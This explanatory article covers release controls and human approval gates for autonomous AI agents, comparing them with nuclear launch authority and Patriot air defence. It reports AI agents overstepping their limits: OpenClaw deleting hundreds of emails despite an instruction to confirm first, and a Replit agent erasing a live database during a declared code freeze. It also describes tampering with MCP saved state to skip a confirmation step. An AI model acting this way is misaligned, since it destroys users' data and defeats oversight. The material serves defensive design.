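# Human authorisation and release controls for autonomous AI agent actions

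## What is the difference between an approved plan and permission to act?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out a series of actions with software tools. Agents write and install code, place orders, answer customers and pay bills, and some of these actions are hard or impossible to undo. Release controls let a person or organisation decide whether such an action goes ahead. They rest on a distinction familiar from accounting, between agreeing to pay a bill and sending the money. An agent can have a correct payment ready before anyone has decided to send it. Under a two-stage release control, approving the plan does not release its actions, which need a separate decision later.

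The example of a company asking its agent to pay a supplier's invoice illustrates most of the vocabulary. On Monday the agent proposes to "pay approved invoices this week", meaning invoices that a colleague has already matched with goods received, and the finance manager agrees. This agreement is a plan approval, a decision that a proposed course of action is acceptable, made before its steps run. Coding agents offer the same step, as in xAI's *Plan Mode*, where the agent explores the code and drafts a plan for the user to approve before it edits anything.

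The company also has a standing rule, a decision made in advance about every action of a stated kind. This one lets the agent pay "up to 1,000 dollars" without asking anyone. Other standing rules block a kind of action or send it to a person for review.

On Wednesday an invoice for 940 dollars arrives. Its arrival is a trigger, an event or condition that releases an action, stops it or sends it for review. The agent reads the invoice and writes a tool call, which is one request to a program or service with its exact arguments, in this case to send 940 dollars to the account ending 4471 now. Writing the call moves no money. The agent runtime, the ordinary software around the model, receives the call and carries it out, holds it or refuses it. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) treats the runtime as part of what it calls the "harness". The gate is the point where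 the system holds the payment until the conditions for it are met, and the release is the final decision that lets this one payment run now.

| | In the invoice example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plan approval | "Pay approved invoices this week" | Which invoices, how much, to which account |
| Standing rule | "Up to 1,000 dollars" | Which supplier, which account, how many payments |
| Trigger | The invoice arrives | Whether the invoice is genuine |
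| Release | Pay 940 dollars to the account ending 4471 now | Nothing about this payment |

A release does not have to come from a person. The runtime can compare the tool call with the rule and let it through, since 940 is less than 1,000. Payment firms already sell something similar. The law firm Freshfields (2026) describes pre-funded "AI wallets" from which an agent can spend within a capped budget without approval of each transaction. The rule and the release are still separate, and one can lapse without the other. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent that keeps its standing permission to place orders of up to 10,000 dollars each, while the authorisation for one order goes stale because someone has withdrawn an approval it depended on.

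### The account number changes

Suppose that on Wednesday, just before the payment runs, the agent receives an email saying that the supplier has changed banks and asking for payment to the account ending 9032. The agent updates the supplier's record and rewrites the tool call. The payment still meets every condition that the manager agreed to on Monday: a colleague has approved the invoice, the week is the same, and the amount is under the limit. But the money is now going to an account that nobody at the company has considered.

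An email announcing a supplier's new bank account may be genuine or fraudulent. The manager's approval of the plan does not show which, because the manager gave it before the new account came up. The standing rule does not help either, because it limits only the payment amount.

The town of Arlington, Massachusetts, lost nearly 446,000 dollars to a similar trick that involved no AI agent. According to Government Technology's *How Email Scammers Hit Arlington, Mass., Covered Their Tracks*, criminals read employees' email, found a real exchange with a vendor about payment problems, and posed as the vendor to ask the town to switch from cheques to electronic transfers. The next four monthly payments went to the criminals. The town did owe the money to the vendor, which was working on its high school, but sent it to the wrong destination. It discovered this when the vendor reported that it hadn't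 been paid. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) put losses from this type of fraud, called business email compromise, at 3 billion dollars in 2025.

To address this gap, the Massachusetts Office of the Inspector General recommends that staff confirm new bank details by telephone, using a number they obtained independently of the email or invoice that contained the change. The call checks whether the new details are genuine, a question that arose after the plan was approved and is separate from whether the bill is due.

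Agents make such gaps more common because they take many steps between the request and the act. In *From Intent to Execution Grant*, Wu, Zhang, Wang and Jiang (2026) describe how a system interprets a request as a goal, refines the goal into a plan, turns the plan into tool calls and ends with a concrete operation that has an amount and a recipient. That operation may differ materially from the plan, and evidence or policies may have changed along the way. Wu and colleagues work for a security company, which gives them some interest in finding the problem serious, but their description fits how agents work. Software engineers have an older name for part of the problem, "time-of-check to time-of-use": a program checks something, it changes, and the program acts on the outdated result. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built 66 realistic user tasks to test agents for this fault.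 Their three countermeasures together reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in the agents' executed runs from 12% to 8%.

### A request to wait is not a gate

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to "confirm before acting", but it deleted hundreds of emails from her inbox, as reported in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. A screenshot that Willison (2026) reproduced shows the agent issuing commands to delete old messages while she asks what it is doing. Her instruction was text for the model to read, and evidently nothing in the runtime held the delete commands until she answered.

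*Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture for programmers, finds the same fault in a case from July 2025. A coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database during a code freeze that its user had repeatedly declared. According to the slides, the freeze existed only in words, while the agent's credentials were real.

A gate therefore has to sit in software that the model cannot bypass, close to where the action takes effect. Wu and colleagues call this the "execution boundary", the last point at which a system can refuse an action before it changes anything outside the system. For purchases, an article in Fortune (2026) puts the check at the retailer's checkout. There, a user's ban on buying stops the transaction even if the agent's application has wider access to the account, since access does not include authority to spend.

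### Four questions behind one button

Now suppose the runtime sends the 940-dollar payment to a person for approval. The manager's screen shows the supplier's name, the amount and an "Approve" button. Somebody clicks it, and the log records an approval. What can the company conclude from that record?

An approval click from a manager's logged-in session may not show who made the decision, because the click could have come from the manager, a clerk at the manager's desk, or another program controlling the browser. A clerk who is authorised to approve spending may also not be authorised to approve a change of bank details.

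The box in this example shows no account number, so the payments to 4471 and 9032 look identical on the screen, and even an honest, careful manager would approve either. According to the UT Austin lecture, the screen should show the targets, values, timing and preconditions of the exact effect, rather than a general "approve deployment".

A user's click to approve a payment could cover only that payment, every payment to the same supplier, or any payment under the limit. The narrowest reading is not always the sensible one. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that several tool calls may carry out a single decision by the user, in which case a new call need not trigger a new approval request. To pay one invoice, for example, the agent might look up the supplier, log in to the bank, send the transfer and file the receipt, and asking for approval at each step would be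 unnecessary. It is harder to define in advance which changes the decision covers. It probably covers making the payment an hour later, but not paying a different account.

Finally, approvals differ in how long they last. In the UT Austin lecture's sample code, an approval expires after 15 minutes and works only once. At the other extreme, clicking "don't ask again" approves the current action and also creates a standing rule for future ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 62% of users of its coding agent had either turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that can do nearly anything on a computer. The figure is the company's own, from a post announcing a mode that relies less on such prompts.

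A better record would keep the answers to these questions separate. The lecture's sample approval contains the identity of an authenticated approver, an expiry time, a single-use number and a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact action. The fingerprint identifies what the approval covers, but it cannot show that the screen displayed the action faithfully or that anybody read it.

### Where the human decision goes

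Zhou and colleagues describe three common points at which to involve a person in an agent's work: before each consequential action, after the action but before its result becomes final, and only when the system detects a risk.

If the agent asks before each action, the manager has a chance to catch the changed account every time, provided that the screen shows it. But each request takes some of the manager's attention. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the dilemma: users who get too many prompts start to click "approve" by reflex, which is called approval fatigue, but an agent that asks too rarely can do irreversible damage.

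When review comes just before the result becomes final, the agent can finish its work first. Coupa, which makes software for company spending, has an agent that assembles payments into batches. Coupa (2026) reports that in its first five weeks in production, the agent ran 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth 20.1 million dollars. Coupa's announcement does not describe the release step. *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*, a trade-press report from PYMNTS, adds that a human or a separate system must approve the release before the money moves. The batches averaged about 171 payments and 1.4 million dollars. If one decision releases a whole batch, every payment in it is formally approved, but the reviewer could easily miss a single altered account number among 171 lines. This arrangement also needs a stage at which the result can still be withheld, as when a draft waits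 in a queue. A transfer can no longer be withheld once it has settled, and Arlington's bank recovered only about 3,000 dollars.

With the remaining option, the agent works alone until a warning condition occurs. For payments, PYMNTS suggests conditions such as a sudden change to a supplier's bank account, an unusually large invoice or a new beneficiary. People then review few cases, each with a reason to look closely. But this works only if the list includes the right conditions. Arlington's bank noticed nothing suspicious because the criminals used a legitimate domestic account. A warning about foreign accounts would have missed the fraud, while one about changed payment details would have flagged the first payment.

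Real systems mix standing permission with case-by-case approval. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform on which agents help to run scientific computing jobs, an agent can freely read logs and edit files in the user's own project, but must ask before submitting a job or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. The designers worried that a single write to the agent's configuration, made without asking, could change what the agent needs permission for.

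### When no answer comes

A system that fails closed refuses an action when a required signal is missing, late or invalid. For example, it refuses a payment to a new account if the manager who must approve it is on a plane and can't respond. In Wu and colleagues' scheme, evidence that is unknown, missing, expired or conflicting never counts towards permission. According to the UT Austin lecture, a system should never turn "operator unavailable" into implied permission. Anthropic says that when its coding agent runs unattended in manual mode, the runtime denies calls that need approval unless the user has arranged permission in advance.

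Circumstances can also change while a request waits for approval. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for controlling agents' actions, treats a human approval as one more fact and evaluates the action again under the current rules and circumstances before it can start. If the supplier's record has changed while the request sat in the manager's inbox, this second check may catch the change.

Failing closed delays payments, which can cost money. Many suppliers give a discount for early payment, and Coupa sells another agent that flags invoices whose discounts are about to expire. Suppose the supplier offers 2% off, or $18.80 on this invoice, and a delay forfeits it. If a fraudulent payment would be a total loss, holding the payment is worthwhile only when the chance of fraud is above 2%. The chance should be far lower for an ordinary invoice from a known supplier, but it may well be higher when a change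 of bank account arrives by email. This is an argument for holding that payment and letting the others go through.

Some operators conclude that a check should instead fail open, meaning that requests still get through when the check fails. In June 2025 a fault in Service Control, the part of Google Cloud that checks requests against policies and quotas, set off a worldwide crash loop. It disrupted Gmail, Drive and outside services such as Spotify, according to TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage*. The requests failed because the checker crashed, not because anyone had chosen to refuse them. In its incident report, which the software company Ventrata copied to its status page, Google promises a redesign in which the function "fails open". That is a reasonable choice for a quota check, where the likely harm is some excess use, but it would be a poor one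 for a check on payments to unknown accounts.

A refusal can at least be useful. When the UT Austin system blocks an action, it reports the reason, the state it observed and a proposed next action that has not run. In the invoice example, the manager would land to find a note that the account differs from the one on file, and the payment still on hold until someone rings the supplier.

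## How do armed forces separate a prepared plan from the order to fire?

The company with the invoice loses a discount if it waits. A nuclear force that waits too long for confirmation could lose its missiles before it fires them, but if it doesn't wait, it could start a war because of a computer fault. The United States has worked on this problem since the 1950s. Many of the details are secret, but the public record covers the main steps from the prepared plan to the launch.

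*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of an official Department of Defense handbook, states the aim that a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". The two requirements conflict because each extra lock or signature makes an unauthorised launch less likely but also adds something that can fail when the order is genuine.

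### From the strike plan to the launch

Planning for a US nuclear strike starts long before any crisis. *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle's 2025 study for the Federation of American Scientists, traces it from the president's guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. Planners choose targets to fit the guidance and assign weapons to them. Lawyers check the options against the law of armed conflict, and senior officials approve them and brief the president. The finished options go into a "black book" that stays near the president at all times. If Russia dismantles some missile silos under a treaty, planners remove them from the plan.

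A nuclear strike option is reviewed about as thoroughly as any plan, but approving the plan does not authorise a strike. Only the US president can order one, and the president does not have to consult anyone first. Military advisers may give counsel, but they must then transmit and carry out the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021).

To give the order, the president must first prove their identity. *Right of Launch* (Blair, Philippe and Weiner, 2020) describes how a duty officer in the Pentagon's command centre reads out a sequence of letters, and the president gives the matching response from a laminated card nicknamed the "biscuit". The response shows that the speaker is the president, or at least somebody holding the president's card. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, the FBI recovered his card from a hospital bin. The card's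 contents are often called "the nuclear codes", but they do not unlock any weapon.

The command centre then converts the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of reportedly about 150 characters. The message contains the chosen strike plan, the time of launch, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the missiles. The centre could send it within a minute.

Launch crews take sealed cards from locked safes and compare the codes on them with the codes in the message. If they match, crews of land-based missiles enter the plan number, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the appointed time. These missiles could launch as little as two minutes after the order arrives, while a submarine needs about 15 minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

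*Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines an internal instruction from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear operations. The instruction's timeline runs from transmission of the message through receipt, decoding, validation, authentication and the operation of weapon locks to weapon release. Strategic Command also grades the equipment. For one backup radio link between an airborne command post and the missile silos, it rates 99% connectivity as fully satisfactory and anything below 96% as unacceptable.

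The standard for "never" is far stricter. Until a weapon receives its enabling and arming signals, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation in normal conditions must not exceed one in a billion over the weapon's lifetime. The two figures measure different things, and a fault in one link need not stop an order, because it can travel by several routes. Still, the gap gives some idea of how much more willing the designers were to tolerate a failure to deliver an order than a premature detonation.

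Hayes complains that Strategic Command doesn't combine the chance that crews receive and carry out a valid order with the chance that the weapon then works. If those chances were a hypothetical 95% and 90%, a commander who looked only at the weapon would expect 90% success, but the true figure would be 85.5%. Hayes worries that such overconfidence could make a president more willing to use the weapons.

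### Permission and ability

The 150-character message to the crews contains both permission to fire and the means to do it, so the two are easily confused.

| Item | What it does | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| The president's card | Shows who is giving the order | Unlock a weapon |
| Authentication codes in the message | Let crews check that the order is genuine | Unlock a weapon |
| Unlock codes in the message | Make the chosen missiles able to launch | Show that the president still wants a launch |
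| Launch keys | Let the crew carry out the launch | Fire a missile that is still locked |

The separation allows the president to order a small strike without arming the whole force. Blair and colleagues explain that the crews in that case receive a selective unlock code that works only for particular missiles and targets. They have the keys for the other missiles but can't fire them.

Control gets harder after the first launch. A missile might fail, or the other side might strike back while the president is out of contact. A president who foresees this has good reason to send codes for follow-up strikes along with the first order, or even a universal code that unlocks everything. If the fighting then pauses and the president rules out further use, the crews still hold working codes. To cancel them, the National Security Agency has to issue new ones, and someone has to carry these to every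 missile base and submarine. That often takes a full day at a missile base, and some submarines may need weeks to return to port.

So the president can withdraw permission to fire much faster than anyone can remove the ability to do so. Blair and colleagues conclude that the United States should rely less on limited nuclear strikes. The leftover codes are still a problem for anyone who prefers to keep those options.

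### Locks, and why submarines went without them

Around 1960, American inspectors visiting NATO bases in Europe found an aircraft on a runway, carrying American nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a German pilot in the cockpit. Using the weapons required American permission, but no lock enforced that requirement. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the inspectors asked how he would stop the pilot from leaving, he said he would shoot him, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist in the party, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

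Worries of this kind led to the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. In principle, the lock is a break in the path that arming has to follow, and the code closes it. Because someone without the code could try to guess it or bypass the lock, later designs limit the number of guesses and disable the weapon if anyone tampers with it.

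According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), these locks are meant to delay deliberate unauthorised acts while making authorised use easier. Guards and procedures have to provide the rest of the protection. Blair and colleagues write that the lock on a missile warhead matters mainly in transport and storage, because technicians open it before they fit the warhead to the missile. After that, the barrier to unauthorised launch is a code that the launch system requires.

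A lock's code also has to be secret. In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and lead author of *Right of Launch*, wrote that the Air Force had set the unlock codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros and kept them that way well into the 1970s. He said commanders worried more that a code might delay a genuine launch than that a crew might launch without orders. The Air Force denied this, telling Congress in 2014 that a code of eight zeros had never enabled a Minuteman. If Blair was right, the lock was almost no barrier to anyone who knew about the zeros, and safety depended on the crews and their procedures.

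The Navy openly relied on crew procedures. A submarine at sea is hard to capture, and it carries no foreign pilot who might fly away with the weapons. It is also hard to reach by radio. If its missiles needed a code from shore, an enemy who cut communications could disarm it without finding it. So the Navy divided launch duties among several officers and put the keys in safes. Knight-Boyle reports that a launch needs the captain and three other officers. Crews could technically launch without contact from shore until 1997, when the Department of Defense finished installing coded control devices on the submarine missile force.

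### Permission in advance

In the 1950s presidents went further and gave some commanders permission in advance, because early warning barely existed and orders travelled slowly. In 1956 Eisenhower authorised air defence forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking US territory. By 1959 he had approved broader instructions for certain commanders to follow in a major attack when there was no time or no way to reach him. These standing rules left a good deal to the commander's judgment.

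McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in 1961 that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Russian military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he couldn't reach the president.

A set of orders codenamed "Furtherance", in force from 1957 to 1968, allowed even less deliberation. If the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States, the orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China, without anyone having to establish which had attacked. In October 1968 every adviser at a meeting with Lyndon Johnson recommended major changes, and he made them. One change required commanders to answer a conventional attack with conventional forces only.

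Later presidents withdrew the remaining advance permissions, apparently ending with one for North American air defence in 1992. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officials had come to see that "the risks outweighed the benefits". Much better warning and communications had also made it practical to centralise authority by then.

### Two officers and two strong links

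Centralising the decision doesn't prevent a crew member from acting alone. Under the military's two-person rule, at least two cleared people must be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. The Department of Defense requires each to know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act by the other.

For land-based missiles, the two officers in each launch crew turn their keys at the same time, which counts as one vote. Five crews control a squadron of 50 missiles, and two votes are enough to launch. An unauthorised launch would therefore need at least four officers from two crews, as well as the codes. This part of the design favours "always", because refusal has to be more widespread to succeed. If all six officers in three crews refuse, the other two crews can still launch.

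The second officer can notice a forged message or a rogue colleague, but neither officer can do much about a bad decision by the president, because under their procedure they check only whether the order is genuine.

Engineers built a different pair of checks into the weapon itself. A barrier isolates the parts needed for detonation from outside electrical energy, and switches called strong links control whether that energy can pass through. One strong link responds to a signal of human intent, which a person has to enter because the weapon cannot store it. The other responds to the physical conditions of flight. A ballistic missile leaves and re-enters the atmosphere in a predictable pattern, which sensors such as accelerometers can distinguish from a road accident or a fall in a warehouse.

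The name "intent signal" is misleading, because the signal shows only that somebody acted deliberately, not that the president approved it. Engineers chose a pattern of pulses that lightning or a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Strong links are meant to prevent accidents, and permissive action links to stop people from using the weapon without authorisation.

A 1961 accident shows why flight conditions alone would be a poor substitute for human intent. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and one of its bombs came down by parachute, much as it would have in a real attack. The fall triggered most of the bomb's arming steps, and according to a widely cited account, a single switch prevented a nuclear detonation. The bomb predated the modern strong links.

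The physicist Sidney Drell gave the reasoning behind having two links in 1993. Tests and analysis supported a failure rate of less than one in a thousand for a single link in an accident, but the safety requirement was one in a million. The calculation for two is:

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

If the failures are independent, the first link failing doesn't make the second more likely to fail. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million.

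If a fire hot enough to defeat one link also defeats the other half the time, the risk is 1/1,000 × 1/2, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the permitted risk. Even if only one in a hundred failures of a link comes from something that defeats both, the risk is at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the permitted risk.

That is why the two strong links need different signals, so that a flaw in one is less likely to open the other. Engineers also add "weak links", components that the weapon needs to detonate but that fail early in a fire or crash. An accident severe enough to destroy both strong links should already have disabled the weapon by breaking a weak link. There is no comparable calculation for launch officers. Two people with the same training, reading the same message in the same room, could easily make the same mistake.

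### A false warning in 1979

On 9 November 1979, displays at Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon and the North American air defence headquarters in Colorado showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Officers checked with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected no attack. Test data simulating an attack had got into the live warning computers. The alarm lasted about six minutes.

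The matching displays in three places provided almost no extra confirmation because they took their information from the same source, though their agreement might have looked like strong confirmation to someone at the Pentagon. Checking the sensors could settle the matter because the false data had not come from them. Current US warning policy is meant to provide this kind of independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes "dual phenomenology", the use of two sources that work by different physical principles, such as radar and infrared satellites.

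The false alarm triggered real actions, but all of them were reversible. The fighters that took off, for example, could land again. A missile launch would have needed an order from the president, and the warning displays could not produce one. If the rule had been to release missiles whenever those displays showed an attack, the test data could have started a nuclear war.

The same division exists today. Warning teams first report how confident they are that an attack is under way. If the evidence looks serious, more senior people join an emergency conference, and the president may eventually join too. That conference can discuss the threat, but a separate nuclear decision conference handles any choice of strike option and the order to fire.

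Lack of time weakens the separation between the evidence of an attack and the order to fire. Experts estimate that a president would have less than ten minutes to decide after hearing of a possible attack. Satellites would detect the launch almost at once, but ground radars might need about ten minutes from launch to pick up the missiles. Knight-Boyle points out that a president might therefore order a strike before the radars could confirm anything. The evidence and the order would still be formally separate, but there would be very little time to compare the evidence.

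In the defence act for 2025, Congress also stated a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution" of a president's nuclear decision.

### When the sensor releases the shot

Air defence crews often have even less time, because the incoming missile may be aimed at them. Some systems therefore reverse the nuclear arrangement, so that people choose an operating mode in advance and a later sensor reading can trigger the shot. The American Patriot system can leave firing to the crew or engage automatically when a tracked object meets the criteria for a threat.

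In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the system classified the Tornado as an anti-radar missile because of its flight profile, and the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. Their training had emphasised fast reactions and trust in the system, but had not taught them enough about recognising false alarms. The crew made the decision to fire, but they based it on the system's mistaken classification.

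On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). Officers saw what looked like an incoming missile and ordered the launchers to "ready", expecting to decide afterwards whether to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order to ready the launchers also caused them to fire.

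The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005. It found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. That design might suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq enemy missiles were few and coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board called for more operator involvement and control. Its finding covers the whole system, including poor identification equipment and weak links between units, so it does not show that adding a second button would have saved either aircraft.

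### What US policy requires of people

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapons go through rigorous hardware and software testing. It does not cover cyberspace capabilities or unarmed platforms.

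The word "appropriate" is deliberately loose, and a 2018 US government paper cited by the Congressional Research Service (2026) calls it a flexible term. The requirement does not oblige a person to approve every shot. Under the Pentagon's definition, a weapon may count as autonomous if it can select and engage targets after activation without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Operator-supervised weapons fall between the two, acting on their own while a person watches and can step in.

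Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can depend on how people use it as well as on what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. But in a 2023 interview, the defence company's chief executive said that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. A change of operating procedure could remove that decision without any change to the aircraft.

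In 2026 a White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the policy directive, so its wording may have changed. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that a new version of military targeting doctrine, approved in April, foresees systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee has endorsed a bill that would write the human-judgment standard into law.

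Writing the phrase into law would not settle how long a person's decision remains valid. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The commander approved an attack on the formation, but the directive does not make clear whether the drones may now hunt for its tanks one by one.

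## How does an AI agent stop for approval and resume?

An agent that stops for approval may wait days for an answer, much longer than the 20 minutes between the brigade's approval and its drones' arrival. During the wait, the invoice, the bank details or the agent's own software may change. The agent runtime therefore has to hold the action, keep an exact record of it, and check whether the answer still applies when it arrives.

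### One payment, from proposal to release

When an agent makes the tool call that sends 940 dollars to the account ending 9032, the runtime first checks the call against the rules. A rule can cover every use of a tool or depend on the call's arguments. *Human-in-the-loop*, OpenAI's guide to its toolkit for building agents (the Agents SDK), had examples of both as of April 2026. Cancelling an order always needs approval, while sending an email needs it only if the subject line contains "spam".

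If the rule calls for a person, the runtime stores the call as pending and the agent pauses. In outline, the whole sequence looks like this:

```
when the agent proposes a call:
    record = save(call, user, expiry time, status "new")
    decide(record)

when someone answers a request:
    if the answer is not from a permitted approver: ignore it
    else if record.status is not "pending": return record.status
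    else if the expiry time has passed: cancel(record, "expired")
    else if the answer is no: cancel(record, "refused")
    else:
        add the approval to the current facts
        decide(record)

when a pending record reaches its expiry time:
    cancel(record, "expired")

decide(record):
    result = check(record.call, current rules, current facts)
    if result is "deny":   cancel(record, "denied")
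    if result is "ask":    set status to "pending" and ask a person
    if result is "permit":
        if claim(record) succeeds:
            run(record.call)
            set status to "done"
```

The line that checks for a permitted approver stands in for a good deal of work, such as implementing passkeys or approval on a separate device. The rest is mostly bookkeeping, but it matters that the runtime calls `decide` twice, once when the agent proposes the payment and again after the manager approves it. The second call can still stop the payment if something has changed in between.

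The other is `claim`, which changes the record's status to "started" in one indivisible step and can succeed only once. If the manager double-clicks, or two managers approve at the same moment, both answers may reach "permit", but only one can start the payment. The `cancel` step must not cancel a record that has already been claimed. Otherwise the expiry timer could mark a payment as cancelled when it is already on its way to the bank.

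If the program crashes after it claims the record but before it writes "done", nobody can tell from the record whether the money was sent. Running the call again risks paying twice, so it's safer to leave the record as "started" until somebody has checked with the bank.

### What to save when the answer takes days

With OpenAI's toolkit, a run that needs approval pauses at the end of the turn and returns a list of the pending calls. The developer's program can then save the run's state to a file or database and shut down. That state includes the application's own data, the approval decisions so far, and the unfinished work of any agents the main agent has called. When the manager answers, the program loads the state, marks the call as approved or rejected, and resumes the run where it stopped. If the manager answers only some of the requests, the run can continue with those calls and then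 pause again for the others.

Long waits cause two practical problems. The saved state may contain the application's passwords or keys, so OpenAI tells developers to keep secrets out of it unless they mean to store them. The developer may also have updated the agent since it paused. For that case, OpenAI recommends saving a version number with the state and keeping two versions of the toolkit installed, so that an old run can resume under the old code. The run will then load correctly, but it will still have any fault that the update fixed, such as one in how the agent handles payments.

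Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* (June 2026 copy) describes an approval step that can wait for months or years without keeping an agent running. Its sample program checks that an expense is valid, waits up to seven days for approval, and then processes the expense without checking anything again. That is harmless in the sample, which only tests whether the amount is above zero, but a check on a bank account or a remaining budget could be out of date after a week, and a developer who wants to repeat it has to write that step.

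On 28 July 2026, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, changed how a server asks the user for confirmation. Before then, the server asked while the original call stayed open. Under MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the server ends the call with a result marked "input required". The client, the software on the agent's side, gets the user's answer and sends the call again with that answer and a block of saved state that the server supplied. Any copy of the server can handle the second call, so no machine has to wait for the user.

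The drawback is that the record of the pending action may now pass through software that the server does not control. *Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a request to delete three files. The saved state lists the files and records that the operation is at step 1, before the user confirms. If the server sends this state as plain text, a malicious client can change step 1 to step 2 and replace the three files in the list with the system's password file. The server would then resume after the confirmation step and delete a file that no user had agreed to delete.

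To prevent this, the protocol requires servers to protect any state that affects authorisation with a cryptographic check that exposes tampering. Servers should also tie the state to the user and the original request, and give it a short expiry. Alternatively, a server can store the state and give the client only a reference to it. Körbächer suggests this when the state is large or sensitive, or must keep changing while the client is away. This looks better for a payment that may wait several days, because a short expiry would cancel it before the manager got back.

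### No answer, a refusal, or the same answer twice

Approval requests that fail probably do so mostly because nobody looks at them. Cloudflare shows how to send a reminder after four hours and pass the request to a manager after 24. One of its examples checks for an approval when the time limit runs out and, if there is none, reports the timeout and stops with an error. The seven-day expense example has no such check and processes the expense straight after the wait. If a timeout returns an empty approval, as the first example implies, code copied from the second would pay the expense without anyone's approval.

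Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a much shorter time limit for approving a few dangerous commands. If the agent tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, while running in auto mode in a terminal, the user sees a two-minute countdown. Pressing any key stops the countdown. If it ends without an answer, Claude Code refuses the command and gives the agent instructions for what to do instead, so an agent working overnight can continue with other work. After three unanswered countdowns, further deletions of this kind fail immediately until the user sends a new message.

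Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) lets a user accept, decline or cancel a request. It treats closing the box, pressing Escape or a page failing to load as cancelling rather than declining. Neither declining nor cancelling gives permission, but the server might offer an alternative after a refusal and ask again later after a cancellation.

For a payment or a password, the server sends the user to a separate web page so that the details do not pass through the client. "Accept" then means only that the user agreed to open the page, and the server must check whether the user completed the step there. A server that treated this "accept" as the release would act before the user had completed the payment, and perhaps before they had seen the page.

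In OpenAI's toolkit, the agent carries on with its task after a person rejects a call, and that person can attach a message for the model. If the rejected call was a payment, "Wait until accounts has phoned the supplier" is more useful than a plain no, because the agent might otherwise look for another way to make the payment.

An approval can also cover more than the person intended. OpenAI's version of "don't ask again" marks a tool as always approved for the rest of the run, and the setting remains in place when the program saves and reloads the run. Because it applies to the whole tool, an approval given for a payment to 4471 could also allow a later payment to 9032.

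A client may send an approved call twice because the network failed or because someone is trying to reuse the approval. Setting an expiry time and tying the approval to a particular user limit this, but according to the Model Context Protocol, they do not guarantee single use. If an action must happen only once, the server has to record which approvals it has used, with enough detail to distinguish a repeat from a second genuine request. For example, the payment calls for two 940-dollar invoices from the same supplier are identical unless they include the invoice numbers.

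### An approval that only updates the facts

*Faramesh*, designed by Amjad Fatmi of Faramesh Labs, makes the second check part of what approval means. The system makes every decision with one function:

decision = Eval(A, P, S)

A is the action, rewritten in a standard form so that different wordings of the same action look identical. P is the set of rules in force. S is the current state, such as how much the agent has spent and which approvals have arrived. The function returns "permit", "defer" or "deny", and the action runs only on "permit". A person reviews the action only if the function returns "defer". Their approval changes S, and the system then evaluates the stored action again without asking the model to rewrite it.

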